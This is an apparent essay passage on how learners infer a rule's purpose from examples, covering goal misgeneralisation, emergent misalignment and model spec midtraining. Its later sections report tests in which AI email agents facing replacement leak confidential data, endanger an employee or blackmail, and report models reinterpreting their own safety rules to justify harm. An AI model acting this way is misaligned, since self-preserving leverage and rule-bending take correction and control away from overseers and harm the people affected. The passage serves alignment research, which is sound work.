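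The students did both. After the researchers adjusted for area, 87 per cent of the inside points were in the corners. Of the outside points, 97 per cent were in the band nearest the rectangle, 3 per cent in the middle band and practically none in the farthest.

The learners also drew different conclusions depending on where they thought the points came from. Those who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, whether or not they had acted as teachers themselves. Another 29 students, who picked their own points and then learned whether these were inside, showed no significant preference for corners. Beliefs about the source may not fully explain this difference, because the last group also saw different points. Rectangles are also much better defined than purposes, since everyone in the game knows in advance what kinds of answer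 are possible.

The experiment still points to a problem with teaching from clear cases alone. The students put their outside points right next to the boundary. The developer used a couple out walking, which is about as far from the boundary of a vehicle ban as a case can be. She left out the memorial truck, which is close to the boundary, because her colleagues argued about it. A learner that trusted her to be a helpful teacher could take the omission as a hint that the truck is allowed, as in the two-rule park. If she wanted gatekeepers to follow the wording strictly, that trust would have led the learner to the wrong conclusion.

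Designers can build this kind of trust into a machine. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied how people teach regular expressions (formulas that describe patterns in text) by giving examples of strings that match and strings that don't. The examples came in clusters rather than as independent draws, and the clusters made learning much easier. As a proof of concept, the researchers then added reasoning about the teacher to an existing learning algorithm. The gain depends on examples from people who were trying to teach, and a file of undisputed cases may contain few of these.

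### Children, dice and a notorious gambler

One objection is that if the argument from clear cases were sound, nobody could ever have learned the purpose of anything. A child also sees only a few examples of any rule, and endless purposes would fit them, yet children do learn what rules are for.

The argument shows that labels alone cannot select a purpose, but leaves open that a learner might bring something else that can. Children plainly bring a great deal, including attention to how other people produce the evidence, which Shafto, Goodman and Frank trace back to early childhood in *Learning from others*. In a study by Xu and Denison that the 2014 paper describes, infants watched someone draw balls from a bin. They were surprised when a blindfolded person drew an unlikely ball, but much less so when the person could see into the bin and might have been choosing.

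Such attention can also mislead. Topál and colleagues tested ten-month-olds on a well-known task in which an adult repeatedly hides a toy under one container and then, in full view, hides it under another. Infants tend to keep searching under the first. They made this error significantly less often when the adult did not call their name or look back and forth between them and the container. One reading is that these teaching signals had led infants to treat a few hidings as a general lesson about where the toy belongs.

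Children also bring a sense of what people are likely to want. Lon Fuller introduced a remark of Ludwig Wittgenstein's about this into the debate over the park rule. Someone says, "Show these children a game," and the other person teaches them to gamble with dice. The speaker protests that he didn't mean that kind of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice and ruled them out for the protest to be true, and he implies that the answer is no.

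Fuller used the example in *Human Purpose and Natural Law* (1958), first published in 1956. He later explained that he wanted to show how reflecting on imagined situations can clarify what people were trying to do. Hart responded to it in his 1958 article on positivism, and Fuller wrote in reply that he was puzzled to see Hart find anything new in so simple a point.

Fuller developed the example further in an exchange with the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who had dismissed the idea behind it as a myth. *A Rejoinder to Professor Nagel* (Fuller, 1958) argues that people act within a framework of purposes, and that the facts in front of them bring only some of these purposes to mind. Fuller could walk to the library and come back absorbed in a book without ever forming the conscious purpose of returning to his office. Similarly, people get out of bed without asking whether the floor is still there.

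Fuller added that if he had been speaking to a notorious gambler, he might well have said "but not your kind of game". The speaker can leave dice unmentioned only when he can count on the listener to share his view of what is suitable for children. In Bayesian terms, an ordinary listener gives dice so little prior weight that no example has to rule them out, but the gambler gives them enough that the speaker has to rule them out explicitly.

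In the same rejoinder, Fuller invented a series of lawsuits over a horse. In the first, a buyer pays with a forged note, and the court returns the horse to its owner because he never lost title. In the second, the forger has already sold the horse to someone who knew nothing of the fraud. As worded, the earlier ruling seems to entitle the owner to this horse too, but the new court lets the innocent buyer keep it, since trade would suffer if buyers had to investigate how every seller got his goods. The court says the earlier judges had not been thinking of such a buyer. In the third, the innocent buyer sells to a man who had heard about the fraud, and the court lets that man keep the horse because otherwise publicity about the fraud could make it impossible to sell. Fuller left his readers to decide the last case, in which the man who buys from the innocent buyer is the forger himself.

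Fuller thought that a sequence like this allows people "to see more truly what they were all trying to do from the beginning", even if the courts are fifty years apart and in different countries. But he conceded that the sequence would make no sense to a person who knew nothing of property, sale or contract. So even when the cases are hard and come with reasons, the learner needs background knowledge that the cases do not supply.

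### How much of the background comes from text

A network that starts from random numbers and sees only five features per arrival is like the person who has never heard of property. By contrast, a language model's pretraining corpus is full of people explaining or assuming what rules are for, so it is reasonable to expect pretraining to shift the model's weights towards purposes that people take seriously.

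Some evidence suggests that pretraining brings models close to human habits of induction. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a task that psychologists had used with people. The learner sees small sets of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, guesses which of them are "wudsy", and finds out the correct labels after each set. The hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or it might depend on the other objects in the set. Although nobody had built logical concepts into the language models, across four experiments they matched the pattern of human answers at least as well as the best earlier models, which were Bayesian and started with logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not".

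In the same experiments, the language models and the Bayesian models both fitted the human answers well but made qualitatively different predictions about which rules a learner infers. A developer faces a similar problem when two purposes fit the same labelled cases but differ on others. The rule for "wudsy" also has no purpose. The task tests how a learner combines features, and a model could do well at it without having learned why anyone would want a quiet park.

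Text probably conveys more of the background that matters than it seems to, even though people rarely write down what everyone takes for granted. Few people have ever written that one shouldn't teach toddlers to play dice for money, for example, but a model can pick up the attitude from thousands of descriptions of what adults do teach toddlers and from stories in which characters are shocked to find a child gambling. People who have never heard the rule stated learn it in much the same way.

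The harder limit is that a learner can get only a general expectation about what rule-makers want from text. It can learn why most councils ban vehicles, but a particular council may have a different reason. Suppose there is an old reservoir under the lawn, and the council's engineers have warned that its roof will not bear heavy loads. The vans still violate the rule and the walkers still comply, so the labels are unchanged. A model that understands ordinary parks very well will assume the rule is meant to keep the paths safe and limit noise, so it will allow the memorial truck. But this council may object most to a truck left permanently on the grass.

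## Which of several fitting patterns trained networks adopt

A model that has read about ordinary parks may guess the reservoir council's purpose wrongly, but only an experiment can show what a trained network will guess. Researchers build a training set in which two patterns always give the same label, then test the system on cases where they give different labels. For the park, everything banned in the training set might be both noisy and a vehicle, and the test would use silent vehicles and brass bands. The training labels fit both patterns, so a consistent preference for one of them on the test comes from the system itself and is usually called its inductive bias.

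### Sentiment, punctuation and blue circles

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran tests like this on two versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They put 16 labelled examples in the prompt and asked for the label of a new case, without changing the network. In one set, every review labelled 1 praised a film and every review labelled 0 complained about a restaurant, so the label could depend on sentiment or on topic. A review that praises a restaurant would be labelled 1 by sentiment and 0 by topic.

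Both versions strongly favoured sentiment over topic and over features such as length and the final punctuation mark. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the original version tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the version with extra training in following instructions used meaning. On a set of online comments, neither version showed a clear preference between toxicity and the other features.

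The researchers then tried to change these preferences. On the sentence task, they told the instruction-trained version to label by whether the text came from a government document or from fiction, and its agreement with that feature rose from 28.7 to 70.7 per cent. When they told it to use shared words instead, agreement fell slightly, from 39.2 to 35.4 per cent. On the reviews, it kept labelling by sentiment even when an instruction named punctuation or when half the examples contradicted sentiment. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may have other preferences. But the experiment shows how a model can appear to learn a task from a few ambiguous examples when its existing bias happens to suit that task.

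An experimenter who chooses two features in advance learns only which of those two the model relies on more. The "wudsy" task, in which a learner works out a hidden rule about coloured shapes, allows a broader check because the model can output its own rule in words. Loo and colleagues used 112 rules, 34 of which needed only simple logical combinations of features. On those 34, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly labelled 98.7 per cent of the objects in the last quarter of each list, compared with 93.2 per cent for people.

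When the researchers also asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using, its accuracy fell to 93.4 per cent, and its final rule matched the hidden one in only 44.1 per cent of cases. The Bayesian model they used for comparison matched the hidden rule in 82.4 per cent. When the hidden rule was "circle and blue", GPT-4 gave "large and blue", which fitted 85 per cent of the labels it had already seen. GPT-4's own labels agreed with its stated rules 96.3 per cent of the time, so those rules were probably close to whatever produced the labels.

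A rule like "large and blue" is not strictly a candidate, because it gets some of the known labels wrong. Still, the result shows that a high score doesn't prove a model has found the rule. People may use similar approximations, but in an earlier study, participants' descriptions of their rules were too vague to compare.

Loo and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma, a smaller model, in two ways. Training on the correct labels brought its accuracy to 92.7 per cent, but its answers accounted for only 57.6 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Training on the proportion of people who had called each object "wudsy" raised that figure to 84.8 per cent. The benefit carried over to 20 untrained rules that shared parts with the training rules, but barely to rules about which colour was in the majority or minority. This suggests that a record of how people divided over each case may be more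 useful than a set of correct answers to a developer who wants the gatekeeper to extend the park rule as local people would.

### The coin at the end of the level

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a system, called an agent, by rewarding it for results instead of giving it labelled cases. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but pursued a goal its designers had not intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses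 the coin experiment to explain the term.

The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, just as "ban vehicles" and "ban dangerous things" give every delivery van the same label.

Counting how often the agent gets the coin can hide the error, because an agent can hit the coin just in passing. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent, used to estimate how often such accidental hits happen, got it in 55.50 per cent.

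Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2 per cent of training levels separated the two goals by putting the coin in a random place. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. A little variety is not always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying partly on location until the region was quite large.

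### An explanation nobody had listed

In another of their mazes, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggested that it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze to check this. Computer images store colour in separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either of those channels. Given a choice between a green line and the yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

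These agents differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. The researchers concluded that most of the apparent preference for colour came from which channel an agent had happened to learn from. This explained much of the variation between agents, but not all of it. Of 512 agents they trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

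The original test was meant to determine whether the agent had learned "yellow" or "line", but many agents seem to have learned "bright in the green channel" or "bright in the red channel" instead. Someone testing a park gatekeeper could also consider too few patterns. If the gatekeeper admits the memorial truck, the tester may conclude that it has learned to ban unsafe things rather than anything called a "vehicle", when it has actually learned to ban anything whose description mentions movement.

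Networks do not always favour colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) report that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach either one object or two different objects in succession, then offered each agent hundreds of pairs of objects, most of them new to it. Training did not require agents to choose consistently across pairs, but a single score for each object was enough to predict which of two the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for checking.

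After training on the second object, the agent still had some preference for features of the first, even those the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could substantially change the agent's final preferences. Two developers who use the same park labels could therefore get different gatekeepers if their models' earlier training differed.

### When only the seed differs

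Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents illustrate a problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). D'Amour's team trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, changing only incidental choices such as the random seed. Models that did equally well on held-back cases behaved differently from one another on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. These differences indicated that the data had not determined which pattern a model adopted, since models pushed towards the same shortcut should all have shown the same fault.

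This work did not identify what inside the models caused the differences. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, investigated the cause in a small artificial world where they knew the right answer to every question. The world has 5,175 cities, each with a position on a map. The networks never receive these positions, only statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities identified by codes. To predict such statements well, a network has to build some internal picture of where the cities are.

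Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on seven kinds of geometric statement. The runs differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each network on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In every training question, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were outside them. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups. The training answers therefore fit both a method that works for any four cities and one that works only when all four are in the same group.

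By the end of pretraining, the networks' losses (their average prediction errors) were all within 5 per cent of each other. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always answering with the most common angle would score 0.10, and 216 of the 278 runs scored no higher than 0.205, the threshold Yang and Park set for evidence of generalisation. The median accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind was 0.89, and runs that failed on the mixed questions did as well on the familiar ones as runs that succeeded.

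A developer who looked only at familiar cases would have had little chance of choosing a run that generalised well. Pretraining loss was not much help either, since only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best, about what random selection would give. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned each of 43 randomly chosen networks ten times, and the pretraining seed accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in the results.

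### Transplanting what a network has learned

Yang and Park suspected that the difference came from the networks' representations of the cities, meaning the internal activity that each city's code produces. They first tested whether a good representation would be enough. In a separate version of the experiment, they fed the cities' true positions into the network throughout training, and accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the positions among the cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, although the network still learned the familiar questions.

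They then copied a representation from one of the best runs, which they called the teacher, into runs that had generalised badly. The recipient continued its pretraining on ordinary statements, with an extra error term

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here x is a piece of text, θ is the recipient's adjustable numbers, and h₅ is the activity after the fifth of the network's six layers. The term is zero when the recipient's activity matches the teacher's and grows with the difference between them. Yang and Park kept this term while fine-tuning the recipient on the angle task, still using only questions within one group.

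For comparison, they trained the same recipients to copy the teacher's behaviour by matching the probabilities it gave to each possible next character in the pretraining text. A third recipient had been pretrained on text in which no statement related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, so it had formed two unconnected maps. The table gives each recipient's accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning.

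| What the recipient copied | First poor run | Second poor run | Run with two separate maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| The teacher's behaviour | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| The teacher's behaviour, with five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 | not tested |
| The teacher's representation | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.320 |

Copying behaviour did bring the networks' outputs closer together. In the two poor runs, the share of cases where teacher and recipient predicted the same most likely next character rose from 81 per cent to 83 or 84 per cent. There was little left to copy because their predictions already matched on most of the text. The developer has the same problem with vans and walkers, since every candidate purpose implies the same label for them.

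The two separate maps were also hard to join by ordinary training. Yang and Park further trained networks of this kind on the missing statements about cities in different groups, but none of the 25 runs generalised to mixed questions.

They also made accuracy on familiar questions a better guide to generalisation by limiting how quickly the representation could change during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can fit the training answers by reshaping a poor representation. With the limit in place, many of the poor runs could no longer learn even the familiar questions well, and the correlation between accuracy on those questions and generalisation rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

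Part of this held up in Pythia, a family of language models pretrained with ten different seeds at each of several sizes. Yang and Park taught these models invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. The training included questions about the person's country for 240 of 400 people, and the test asked about the other 160. The weakest of the ten models with 160 million parameters scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.403 after copying a stronger model's representation. A control that held the model close to its own original representation scored 0.256. At 410 million parameters, copying from deep layers beat the same control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying from shallower layers added little or nothing at either size, and copying behaviour again helped little.

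The experiment is better evidence that pretraining limits what a network can generalise than that it makes a network adopt one purpose rather than another. The tasks involve geometry and combining facts, not norms, and every question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone wanted. The poor runs mostly got the mixed questions wrong without consistently applying a rival method, unlike the CoinRun agent, which consistently ran to the right. Even the transplants reached only about 0.3, far below the 0.90 that the true positions made possible, and Yang and Park could not say which property of a representation makes it a good one. Nobody has repeated the experiment with hundreds of large language models, which would be extremely expensive.

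### Patterns wider than the examples

The gatekeepers discussed so far might learn the wrong rule for the park, but fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that its training set never mentions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared.

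The code was nearly identical in both sets, so the difference must have come from what the surrounding text implied about why someone would write it. Writing flawed code for an unsuspecting user fits both the narrow pattern "write flawed code" and the much wider pattern "act against the user's interests". The wider pattern fits poorly when the user wants the code for a security course.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also offers evidence that the wider pattern is already in the model before fine-tuning. The researchers found that harmful training in four unrelated subjects shared a small set of directions in the network's internal activity. When they removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as high as 45.4 per cent.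 *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible finding, that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work that found the effect across many model families and sizes. It also reports that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers,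 and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Some of the disagreement may therefore be due to differences in measurement. Researchers still don't know why such narrow training has such broad effects.

These experiments mostly used harmful training data, and labels for a park are harmless, so a developer shouldn't assume that her gatekeeper will turn hostile. But the count of 57 rules covered only rules about what may enter the park. A training set that shows many people being turned away might also fit a general habit of being strict with the public. That habit might show up only when someone at the town library asked the same model to waive a fine.

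## Stating the purpose in documents before training on examples

A developer who fears that her gatekeeper will learn the wrong pattern, or one that it would also apply at the town library, could first give it a document explaining what the rule is for, such as a page from the council's engineers about the old reservoir under the lawn. Researchers have begun to test whether reading such an explanation changes what a model learns from the same examples.

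Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, sometimes with reasons. Some developers call theirs a constitution. Developers usually teach a spec by fine-tuning the model on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec. Li and colleagues suspected that this sometimes fails because the conversations fit more than one principle, as the examples of vans and walkers do.

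Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They start with a base model, which has finished pretraining but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. They then train it to predict the text of a large and varied set of synthetic documents (documents written by a language model) that discuss what is in the spec and why. After this midtraining, they fine-tune the model on examples of the desired behaviour. For the park, the documents might be council minutes, newspaper reports and letters about the weak roof of the reservoir, and the examples would be the same vans and walkers as before.

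### Two reasons to like cream cheese

For their first experiment, Li and colleagues needed examples that fit two values equally well. They used chats in which an assistant states its cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value cheap and widely available things, because they favour American things, or without holding any wider value.

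The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec came to prefer more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the pro-American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

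The two copies had the same examples, so the difference must come from the documents. The documents might have changed what the model learned from the cheese chats, or they might have made it favour affordable things regardless of later training. As a control, Li and colleagues gave some copies the documents and general training in following instructions, but not the cheese chats. These copies showed the intended value less than copies that had both.

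Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured the two effects separately. If T is a model's score on the tests for a value, they calculated

T(documents and examples) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model scores 0.30 with neither the documents nor the examples, 0.50 after the documents alone, 0.35 after the examples alone and 0.70 after both. The documents add 0.20 on their own and 0.35 when the examples follow, so the expression equals 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. If it were zero, the documents would add the same amount with or without the examples. The table gives the actual results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

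| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

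Seven of the twelve intervals lie above zero, one of them barely. Llama has the largest effect for pro-American values and none for affordability, while Nemo has the reverse. Baines and colleagues concluded that the combined effect is small and inconsistent in models of this size, but found strong evidence that the documents had a direct effect. After training on the pro-American documents, three of the models were more pro-American without the cheese chats than with them. These figures come from one training run per condition, and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring.

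If the direct effect is the larger one, a model in this experiment learns its value mainly from the documents, and the examples contribute little. That would fit the argument about clear cases, since the cheese chats contained no information that distinguishes the two values. A developer who only wants her gatekeeper to protect the reservoir may not care whether the documents' effect is direct.

### From conversations to actions

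Li and colleagues also tried the method on more serious behaviour. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can then prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger.

Li and colleagues ran this experiment on two Alibaba models already trained to act as assistants. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort an agent's judgement, and why an agent that knows little about its situation should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single conversational exchanges, whereas the test involved tools, long documents and a temptation that the model had to discover for itself.

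The table shows how often the models took harmful actions. The "re-measured" columns are from Baines and colleagues, who reran the test on the models Li and colleagues released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Re-measured | Qwen3-32B | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the spec | 68% | 67.4% | 54% | 50.9% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 47.9% | 14% | 14.0% |
| Documents, then examples with written reasoning | 5% | 3.3% | 7% | 10.7% |

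Baines and colleagues also trained their own versions of Qwen2.5-32B and got 6 per cent with the documents and 44 per cent without them, so this result is much better supported than the cheese result. The documents helped even when the examples contained no reasoning. On both models, documents followed by these examples did better than examples with written reasoning but no documents.

The advantage of adding documents depends on how many examples the developer has. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach a given result. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many plain examples, or a tenth as many examples with reasoning. With the most data, however, Qwen3-32B took almost no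 harmful actions after training on examples with reasoning, even without the documents. The documents could not improve on that, so a harder test would be needed to show whether they still helped.

These figures also do not prove that the reasons in the documents caused the results. A spec describes behaviour as well as giving reasons for it, and a model that has read thousands of pages about agents who calmly accept being replaced might copy them without using the explanation.

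### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

To find out what the reasons contribute, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values and motives behind each one, and the third split each rule into many subrules to match the second's length. They used equal amounts of documents and examples for all three.

Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules, so adding detail helped even without reasons. The specs differed more clearly in policy misuse, the researchers' term for a model reinterpreting one of its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B the rate was 20 per cent with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons. On Qwen3-32B the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

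Policy misuse resembles the argument of Fuller's judge, who starts with a ban on absinthe and ends by requiring its general sale. His mistake came from reasoning about the statute's purpose. In this experiment, explaining the reasons for the rules reduced policy misuse, although it could have given the models more material for excuses. Perhaps a reading that defeats a rule is easier to reject when the text beside the rule explains what it protects. But the explanations also included arguments for following the rules, so they may have made the models more willing to comply without improving their understanding of any purpose. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, and it covers only two models and one family of tests.

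For the park, subrules would be a longer list of banned vehicles, such as vans, motorcycles and tractors. If the list included trucks on pedestals, it would settle whether the memorial is allowed as well as any reason could. Without that entry, a gatekeeper that knew about the reservoir could still work out that several tonnes of steel should not stand on its roof for decades.

### A few examples against the documents

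The cheese chats never contradicted the documents. To see what happens when examples do, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a Charter and choose crews by skill, speciality and how recently they worked, or it can pick the cheapest crew. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same crew, the equivalent of a training set of vans and walkers.

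The researchers tested the models on voyages where the two policies called for different crews. One of the models was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The version trained on documents about the Charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the version trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Documents can therefore determine which policy a model adopts when two policies fit the same examples. This was easier here than it would be with a statement of purpose in the park gate case, because about half of the documents worked through crew assignments, probably including some on which the policies differed.

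Then Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with voyages on which the policies differed, and labelled them to contradict the documents. The Charter model now followed the Charter in only 13 per cent of the test cases, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew in 46 per cent.

This result is consistent with Bayesian learning. Documents work like a prior, whereas a label that contradicts the Charter is direct evidence against it. The 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents because they were the only examples in the set that distinguished the two policies. A small batch of wrong labels can therefore undo a developer's careful description of her purpose if the errors all favour the same rival purpose.

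She might not notice by talking to the model, either. In conversation, the Charter model with the conflicting examples recalled the clauses about as well as the one without them, and was about as likely to claim that it put rules before profit.

Documents gave more protection in the email-agent tests. Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on a set of examples in which 2 per cent showed the opposite of what the spec required. The rate of harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 per cent in the model that had been trained on the documents, compared with 65 per cent in one that hadn't. When 20 per cent of the examples opposed the spec, the model trained on the documents reached 67 per cent, about its rate before any training on the spec. Qwen3-32B returned to its starting rate only when 80 per cent of the examples opposed the spec.

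The researchers also used the invented Charter to test rules that appear in the documents but never in the examples. Seven clauses could decide which crew got a voyage, but the fine-tuning examples, now all labelled by the Charter, depended on only five of them. On cases decided by the other two, the documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter from 19 to 53 per cent, and the rate for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma from 26 to 37 per cent. Both gains shrank when the researchers replaced the worked cases for those two clauses in the documents with general descriptions.

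This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a written description will cover what the examples miss, but it doesn't show whether a model can work out a new verdict from a reason. The experiment measures whether a model will apply a rule it has only read about. The two missing clauses were a weekly limit on voyages and a tie-break in favour of crews with more deferrals that quarter, and nobody could derive the tie-break from the rest of the Charter and its purpose.

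### When other training follows

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, two months before Li and colleagues' results, was more pessimistic. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on roughly 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that choose the well-behaved option in a difficult situation, another on a similar number about systems that choose the harmful option, and the third on neither. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, much of it reinforcement learning.

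On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. On conversations and agent tasks, the effects mostly disappeared. The copy trained on documents about harmful systems usually behaved about as well as the copy trained on documents about good ones, and it behaved better on one test of concern for human well-being. In the conversation tests, both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggested that the documents might have made the subject of alignment more prominent for the model, whichever choice the fictional systems made.

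This doesn't contradict the results of Li and colleagues, because the two studies differ in what the models read and how they were trained afterwards. OpenAI's documents were stories about other AI systems that included reasons for each choice but did not set out the model's own spec. The later training also contained no examples of good conduct, because OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues relied on such examples to turn what the model had read into behaviour. OpenAI named knowledge of a model's spec as something still to try.

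Work at Anthropic suggests that examples of the exact behaviour are not always necessary. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on documents about the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and on fictional stories of admirable AI systems, then gave it a small amount of general chat training. The model's blackmail rate in a test scenario fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target blackmail.

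The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues used tasks chosen to discourage harmful behaviour, which supported the documents' aim, whereas OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. Explaining the different outcomes would require running both kinds of later training on the same model after the same documents, which nobody has yet done. Kutasov also worked on model spec midtraining, so the two favourable studies are not fully independent.

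The crew-assignment experiment suggests that later training is part of the explanation. After fine-tuning on examples that fit both policies, a version of Google's Gemma 4 that had read about the Charter was 34 percentage points more likely to follow it than a version that had not. When Baines and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on the same kind of cases, without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points. A version that reasoned in writing often used ideas from the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew. It had evidently kept the information about the Charter but did not base its final choice on it.

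Similarly, when a team at Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, its early midtrained models could name the traits in the documents but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team got no positive results for weeks, and its later versions improved on most safety tests but not all. Fine-tuning on example conversations was more dependable.

To teach the model when to ask for clarification, the team wrote example conversations in which a user's request was unclear and the model asked a question. The model then began asking for clarification of everything, even "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the set contained too few clear requests to distinguish "ask when the request is unclear" from "always ask".

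### Conflicts that a written purpose leaves open

The Google DeepMind team got its best results from a document that also explained how to trade traits off against each other and when not to follow them. The team did not test this feature separately, but a spec usually has several aims, and a model that has learned all of them still needs guidance for when they conflict.

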